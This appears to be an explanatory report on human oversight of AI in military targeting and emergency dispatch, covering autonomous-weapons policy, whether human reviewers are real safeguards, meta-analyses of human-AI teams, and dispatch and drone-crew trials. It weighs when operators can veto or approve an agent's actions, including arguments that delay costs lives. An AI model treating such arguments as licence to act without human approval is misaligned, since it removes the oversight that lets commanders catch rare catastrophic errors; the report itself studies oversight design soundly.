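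Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, with a person able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. These rules would let people delegate decisions to a weapon in advance, but only within strict limits. They would permit a battery that shoots down missiles, but not an autonomous drone that targets soldiers.

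British targeting teams also have a legal adviser, who advises on whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser, who advises on whether it would be wise, according to Summers. An AI recommendation can blur these two questions. A lawful strike on an enemy commander might still turn a neutral government against the coalition. Summers argues that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should agree now on which judgements must stay human. Whether a strike is wise seems a good candidate, because the answer can change with the day's politics, so it is hard to write into limits beforehand.

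The American directive may not cover the software that caused concern in Minab. It excludes systems that are not weapons, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons should also count as a weapon system. That would cover a future version of Maven that acted alone. Maven as the Pentagon describes it, with a person approving every strike, would still fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, however little time that person had. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive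 does not cover the use and testing of AI specifically.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but doesn't specify when a person must approve an attack. It also aims to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The update was due in early September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece from that week, treated it as still to come, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

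Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks, and asked how the revised autonomous weapons policy would prevent friendly fire, including cases caused by targeting recommendations. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the existing rules, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well they work.

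Congress has considered writing human judgement into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly (2026) proposed a separate bill with the same aim in *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. A law would be harder to change than a directive that the Pentagon reviews every year. But an operator can be fully responsible for a strike without having had time to judge it.

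The U.S. military's AI strategy of January 2026 called for contracts that allow "any lawful use", which would keep the companies that make AI from adding their own restrictions. Anthropic would not allow Claude to control fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The June memorandum goes further and requires that no company be able to block or disable an AI system the military depends on. This leaves only the chain of command with the power to refuse. There is a reasonable case for that, since nobody elected the company, but it makes the operator's own ability to refuse more important.

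### A safeguard or someone to blame?

The usual argument for keeping a person in the loop is that people notice what machines miss. Ramos (2026) makes this argument from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. While leading a U.S. Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on what his snipers, machine-gun team and radio intercepts all indicated was the enemy. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He argues that a machine can't replace human judgement in ground combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

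His example supports a narrower conclusion, that a person can be in a position to answer for an error but not to prevent it. A skilled human made the decision and got it wrong, and Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. He did well to tell his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. This matters for discipline and for learning from the mistake, but it came too late to protect the two Rangers.

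Critics say that a human in the loop is often a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the triage experiment, the researchers told participants to be critical because they were responsible for the agent's behaviour, yet participants felt responsible only for their own decisions and rarely checked the agent's reasons.

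Whether a human reviewer is a real safeguard depends largely on whether they have the knowledge, time and power to change the outcome. A reviewer with half an hour and recent photographs of a building can be one. With 20 seconds, the same reviewer can catch only the most obvious errors, but will still have approved every target. The commander who set that pace decided how good the checks would be. Blaming the reviewer for errors nobody could catch in 20 seconds would leave the pace unchanged for the next campaign.

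### When slower approval costs lives

Delay can also kill people. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from them. Drones that need a constant link to an operator fail when the enemy jams it, and autonomy lets armies keep their own people further from danger. However, CSIS doesn't estimate how many people have died because of slow approval, and it recommends gaining experience in training and exercises, which militaries can do without removing human approval in combat.

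In an invented missile-defence campaign, an agent selects 50 tracks to engage, of which 45 are missiles and five are friendly aircraft. If the crew must approve each engagement, it acts too late to stop four of the missiles but spares three of the aircraft. If each missile that gets through kills three people on average and each aircraft carries two, requiring approval causes 12 deaths and prevents six. If one of the three aircraft is instead an airliner with 150 people on board, requiring approval still causes 12 deaths but prevents 154.

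The case for letting an air-defence agent act alone therefore depends on restricting it to situations where it cannot make rare but very large errors. A commander might allow it to fire without approval over open sea, but require approval near airliner routes. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in well-regulated airspace, where fewer things could cause them to make mistakes.

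There is rarely good reason to rush a planned strike on a building. Waiting half an hour usually does the attacker little harm, while a mistake can kill everyone in a school. If waiting would lead to deaths, for example because a launcher is about to fire, commanders can have that target reviewed first and add reviewers for the rest.

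## Do human-AI teams perform better than people or AI alone?

Human-AI teams usually do better than people without AI, but in most experiments they do worse than the better of the two partners alone, which in decision tasks tends to be the AI. This weakens the case for giving a person the final say, which makes most sense if the person and the AI decide better together than either would alone.

### Two ways to test a team

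Researchers can compare a human-AI team with a person working alone or with whichever partner does better alone. Beating the better partner is much harder. In the earlier example of 100 radar tracks, an operator who always followed the agent would improve from 70 correct answers to 80, which only matches what the agent scores alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared human-AI teams with people alone and with whichever partner did better alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Across 370 effect sizes, teams on average did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

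| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as when an operator labels a track or a medic picks the next patient. Creation tasks, such as writing a text, are open-ended. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, though the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant.

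Which partner was stronger mattered more. In one set of experiments, people alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds in pictures and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That would explain both results, but it is a hypothesis, and the tasks differ in other ways. For example, people can check the AI's suggestion against a picture of a bird, but a fake review may offer little to check. If this is the reason, an AI could help an operator who has a clear view of an aircraft but not one who has only a faint radar return.

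The hotel team also often missed the right answer when one partner had it. If the partners' errors were independent, at least one of them was right on 88% of the reviews, but the team got only 69% right. On the same assumption, the figure for the birds would be 95%, and the team came close to it.

In more than 95% of the systems behind these results, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance. The teams in those experiments outperformed the better partner working alone by 0.22 on average, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

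### Do newer models change the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 but scored 0.35 below the better of the two partners working alone.

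The margins of error of the two analyses overlap, and without the outlying experiments the new figure is 0.20, so the larger shortfall doesn't show that teamwork has got worse. The shortfall is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because the rest came without a score for the AI alone. For the other 91%, nobody can tell whether the person and AI together did better or worse than the AI would have alone.

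In both comparisons, teams did better when the person and the AI divided the work. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas for new experiments because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

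AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. A model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage, agreed with 90% of the first selection decisions and found no wrong numbers. A more important limit is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments. These take a long time to publish, so most of them probably tested weaker models than those available in late 2026. The search also started from reviews of fields such as education, software and creative work, where people rarely have to decide within seconds.

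### An AI that listened for cardiac arrest

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, then send an ambulance and tell the caller how to give chest compressions (CPR). *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of an AI that listened to real emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the AI estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far.

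Across 169,049 calls, the AI caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers caught 77.5%. Whenever the AI flagged a possible arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The main comparison covers 654 calls that the AI flagged correctly.

| | No alert shown | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.70 minutes | 1.71 minutes |
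| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. If the dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner.

Without alerts, dispatchers missed 32 of 336 arrests. At that rate, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 in the alert group, but they missed 22. As a rough estimate, the alert may therefore have changed the dispatcher's mind in eight of the 30 cases where it was needed, though this difference could be due to chance.

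### Was this undertrust?

The dispatchers seem to have relied on the AI too little. One possible reason is that they trusted it too little, but Blomberg and colleagues report no measure of trust. About 82% of the alerts were false, so a dispatcher who thought any given alert was probably wrong had well-calibrated trust.

Even so, ignoring the alerts may have been a mistake, because missing an arrest does far more harm than sending an ambulance on an unnecessary emergency run. Acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and added 1,519 emergency runs, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased total runs by 2.7%, which many people would accept unless ambulances were very scarce. An operator who judges an agent's accuracy correctly can still rely on it too little by acting only when it is probably right.

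The dispatchers may also have had too little information to act on. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the AI gave no reasons for its alerts, so a dispatcher could not tell whether the AI had picked up something they had missed. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

The trial's design may have hidden a benefit as well. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they could have learned from the alerts what to listen for and then done better on calls without them. There was also little room for improvement. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the comparison, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. By a rough calculation,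 the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

Because the comparison left out false alerts, it also can't show how often dispatchers were right to ignore the AI.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

A Swedish trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It covered 1,245 situations in which one ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen, and in about half of the situations the screen then marked the one the AI rated most at risk. The dispatcher still chose who got the ambulance, after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

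The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst. Ties also counted as correct, so random choices would have scored fairly well.

| Who chooses | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the AI | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the AI | 68.3% |
| AI followed every time (estimate) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers with the AI did better than dispatchers without it, but probably worse than the AI alone, which is the usual pattern in the meta-analyses. They chose the patient the AI had marked 80.9% of the time. Overruling it the other 19.1% of the time lowered their overall result by 3.9 percentage points, so in those cases the AI's pick would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. The dispatchers may have had reasons that vital signs don't capture, such as a patient in severe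 pain.

The screen also showed whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The AI's pick was correct 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. Yet dispatchers followed the pick almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%), so they didn't use the confidence display to decide when to overrule the AI.

The AI may also have saved time. The median delay between pressing the button and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the AI's advice and 202 without it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but a tool that shortens the discussion among dispatchers could be useful even if it barely improves their choices.

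The evidence for better choices is weak. The result was only just significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues say that using different random numbers to fill in the missing vital signs can make it non-significant. They also stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations so that it could go into a doctoral thesis. More situations were in the group with advice than in the group without, possibly because some dispatchers repeated the comparison when they got no advice. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, rated the trial as having a high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

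The Swedish dispatchers followed the AI much more readily than those in Copenhagen, perhaps because they had asked for its advice and had to send the ambulance to somebody anyway. In Copenhagen, an unrequested alert interrupted a call, and acting on it could mean an unnecessary emergency run. The two trials differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered, but together they suggest that operators accept advice more easily when it helps with a choice they already have to make.

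Lee and colleagues searched for research on AI in emergency dispatch from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18 studies, of which only these two were randomised trials. Neither trial tested a current language model. Another study used a language model, GPT-4o Mini, which agreed with paramedics on the most urgent request in 76.5% of invented scenarios. This doesn't show that the model or the paramedics were right, or that dispatchers would do better with the model's help.

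Evidence from search and rescue is more limited. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a navigation experiment in which an AI adapted its instructions to the person it was guiding. Adapting the instructions did not improve performance overall, but people were less confused and frustrated when the instructions suited what they already knew.

### A software pilot in a crew of three

Advice is only a small part of a teammate's job. An agent in a crew also has to pass on information, answer questions and notice when others need help. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested this with a real software pilot that was built on a computer model of human thinking and communicated by text message.

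Thirty crews photographed targets from a simulated drone over five 40-minute missions, in much the same set-up as the training experiment described earlier. Students played the navigator and photographer. The pilot was the software in ten crews, another student in ten, and in the other ten an experimenter who knew when to share information and when to ask for it.

| Average | Software pilot | Student pilot | Expert pilot |
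|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates in the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, concludes that crews with the software performed as well on missions as crews of three students. Mission scores did not differ significantly, but with ten crews of each kind, a moderate difference in either direction could have gone undetected. The crews with the software were significantly less efficient at processing targets.

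The comparison also favours the software because it excludes the actual scores from four missions in which the software stopped communicating, even when its human teammates sent clear messages on time. Cooke and colleagues treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for studying how the software works with people when it is running, but a real crew would have to deal with the consequences of a pilot that stopped communicating.

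Before the experiment, the software scored 889 in test runs with simple simulated partners, well above the students' average, but it scored only 608 with real people. It could fly the drone well but had trouble working with human partners, even though the researchers had given them a template for writing messages it could understand. Testing an agent without people can therefore badly overestimate how well it will perform in a crew.

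Crews with the software volunteered less information and repeated more requests than crews with human pilots. Crews with human pilots also asked fewer questions as they gained experience, presumably because they had learned what the others would need, while crews with the software did not. Lyons and colleagues consider this important because members of effective teams anticipate each other's needs. A crew with seconds to respond to a missile has no time to ask the software for information it should already have reported.

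People's behavior may cause some of the problem. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes an earlier experiment on the same task in which participants worked with a human teammate, but some were told that the teammate was a machine. Preliminary observations suggested that those participants ignored the teammate and wrote to it more curtly. Even a better agent might therefore get too little information from a crew that thinks of it as a machine.

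### Recovering from failures

Cooke and colleagues also gave the crews surprises, such as a new target mid-mission. Crews with the expert pilot dealt with far more of them than the other crews. Crews with the software dealt with the fewest, though not significantly fewer than those with a student pilot. A wider review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026), likewise describes teams with autonomous agents as struggling to reorganise when they face a new problem.

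An agent can also cause the problem. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues followed 22 crews through ten missions in the same kind of simulator, but this time an experimenter secretly played the software pilot. Every mission after the first included a display failure and an error by the pilot, such as giving the crew wrong information.

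The crews got better at overcoming display failures but worse at overcoming the pilot's errors. The photographers' trust in the pilot also fell between the first session and the second. One explanation is that a broken display keeps failing in similar ways, so a crew can learn a routine for it, but the crew has to persuade or work around a misbehaving teammate. Crews that had lost trust in the pilot may also have stopped trying to correct it. But each mission had its own targets and failures, so the later pilot errors may have been harder to fix.

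Practice alone may therefore not prepare a crew for an agent that fails. The coordination training described earlier did help crews overcome the pilot's errors, so the kind of practice may matter more than the amount.

### Do laboratory results hold in the field?

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* reviewed 104 studies, of which 12% concerned aviation, the military or defence, 11% emergency response and 9% healthcare, while 19% used games. Performance was the main subject of 24 studies and ethics of only five. Fewer studies involved real stakes than these percentages suggest, because the reviewers sorted studies by task or intended use, so a drone simulation with students could count as military. They also did not formally grade the studies' quality. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier review of 76 studies found that most took place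 in laboratories and had limited relevance to real operations.

Experiments in which a person plays the AI can show how people treat something they believe to be a machine. They are much weaker evidence of how well a crew with a real agent would perform. The person playing the AI understands unclear messages, doesn't crash, and makes mistakes at planned times. Obvious mistakes in every mission also keep the crew alert, whereas a real agent might work well for months before it fails.

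It is harder to predict how results from students and online volunteers will differ from results with professionals. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. Professionals may know more things the AI doesn't, and so gain more from working with it. But they may also be more willing to overrule it, as the Swedish dispatchers did, with worse results.

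The dispatchers in both trials were handling real patients, and like the laboratory teams, they seem to have done worse than they would have by following the AI more often. Simulated stakes are therefore probably not the main reason teams fall short of the AI, which makes the laboratory pattern more believable for emergency dispatch. The evidence applies less directly to military operations, because an enemy may be trying to fool the AI.

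Most laboratory sessions last a few hours, so they can't show whether reliance changes over years. The Swedish trial ran for almost four years, and Spangler and colleagues report no evidence that dispatchers followed the AI less as time went on. They estimated that the odds of following it fell by 2% per month, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07). If real, this decline would reduce the share of advice followed from about 87% to 73% over 46 months. The trial therefore can't establish whether reliance was stable or slowly declining.

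### When the agent is better than its operator

As agents improve, operators will have fewer useful corrections to make, and a larger share of their vetoes will overrule correct decisions. Veto power can then lower accuracy but still be worth keeping if it prevents rare disasters. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about medical diagnosis and bail decisions, where a few errors are extremely harmful.

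Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong. Two of the 300 are gross errors, such as firing on an airliner. An operator with a veto prevents one of the two and corrects 50 ordinary errors, but also overrules 150 correct decisions.

| | Agent alone | With the operator's veto |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 298 | 398 |
| Gross errors | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The veto adds 100 ordinary errors and prevents one gross error, so it is worth having if a gross error is more than 100 times as bad as an ordinary one. Shooting down an airliner is easily that much worse than wasting an interceptor on a decoy. Sending an ambulance to the second most urgent of several low-priority patients is rarely a disaster, so a veto on that decision is harder to justify.

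Trials that measure average accuracy will usually miss this benefit. If gross errors occur twice per 10,000 decisions, a trial the size of the Swedish one would have about a 78% chance of containing none. The Swedish trial's estimate that dispatchers did harm by overruling the AI may be correct for ordinary cases, but it can't show whether they would have stopped a catastrophe.

A more accurate AI can also make more of the most dangerous errors. One of the studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues compared an AI with call-centre specialists at judging how urgent cases were. The AI was right in 60.8% of cases and the specialists in 47.6%. However, the AI underestimated the urgency in 8.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the specialists, who overestimated it in 45.7% of cases, compared with 31.1% for the AI. A dispatch centre could let people raise the AI's urgency rating but not lower it. This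 would let them correct its underestimates, which are the more dangerous errors, but it would also reintroduce many of their own overestimates and use more ambulances. Missile defence has no comparable safer choice, because firing and holding fire can both kill people.

Another option, described earlier, is for the agent to hand over to people only the cases in which its confidence is low. In the Swedish trial, following the AI when its confidence was high and the dispatcher when it was low would have given 71.8% correct choices, almost the same as following the AI every time, while keeping people involved in roughly half of the decisions. But this approach still fails when the agent's confidence is high and its choice is wrong.

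Making an AI agent more accurate can temporarily lower its team's performance. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people learned where an AI tended to fail. An update then made the AI more accurate but lowered the team's performance, because the AI now failed in different places. Operators may need time to relearn an agent's weaknesses after every update, and updates are now frequent.

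The example also assumes that the operator catches half of the gross errors, which is optimistic for someone who sees one gross error in every 5,000 decisions and has seconds to react. If the operator catches only one in ten and still overrules as many correct decisions, a gross error has to be 500 times as bad as an ordinary one before the veto is worth having.
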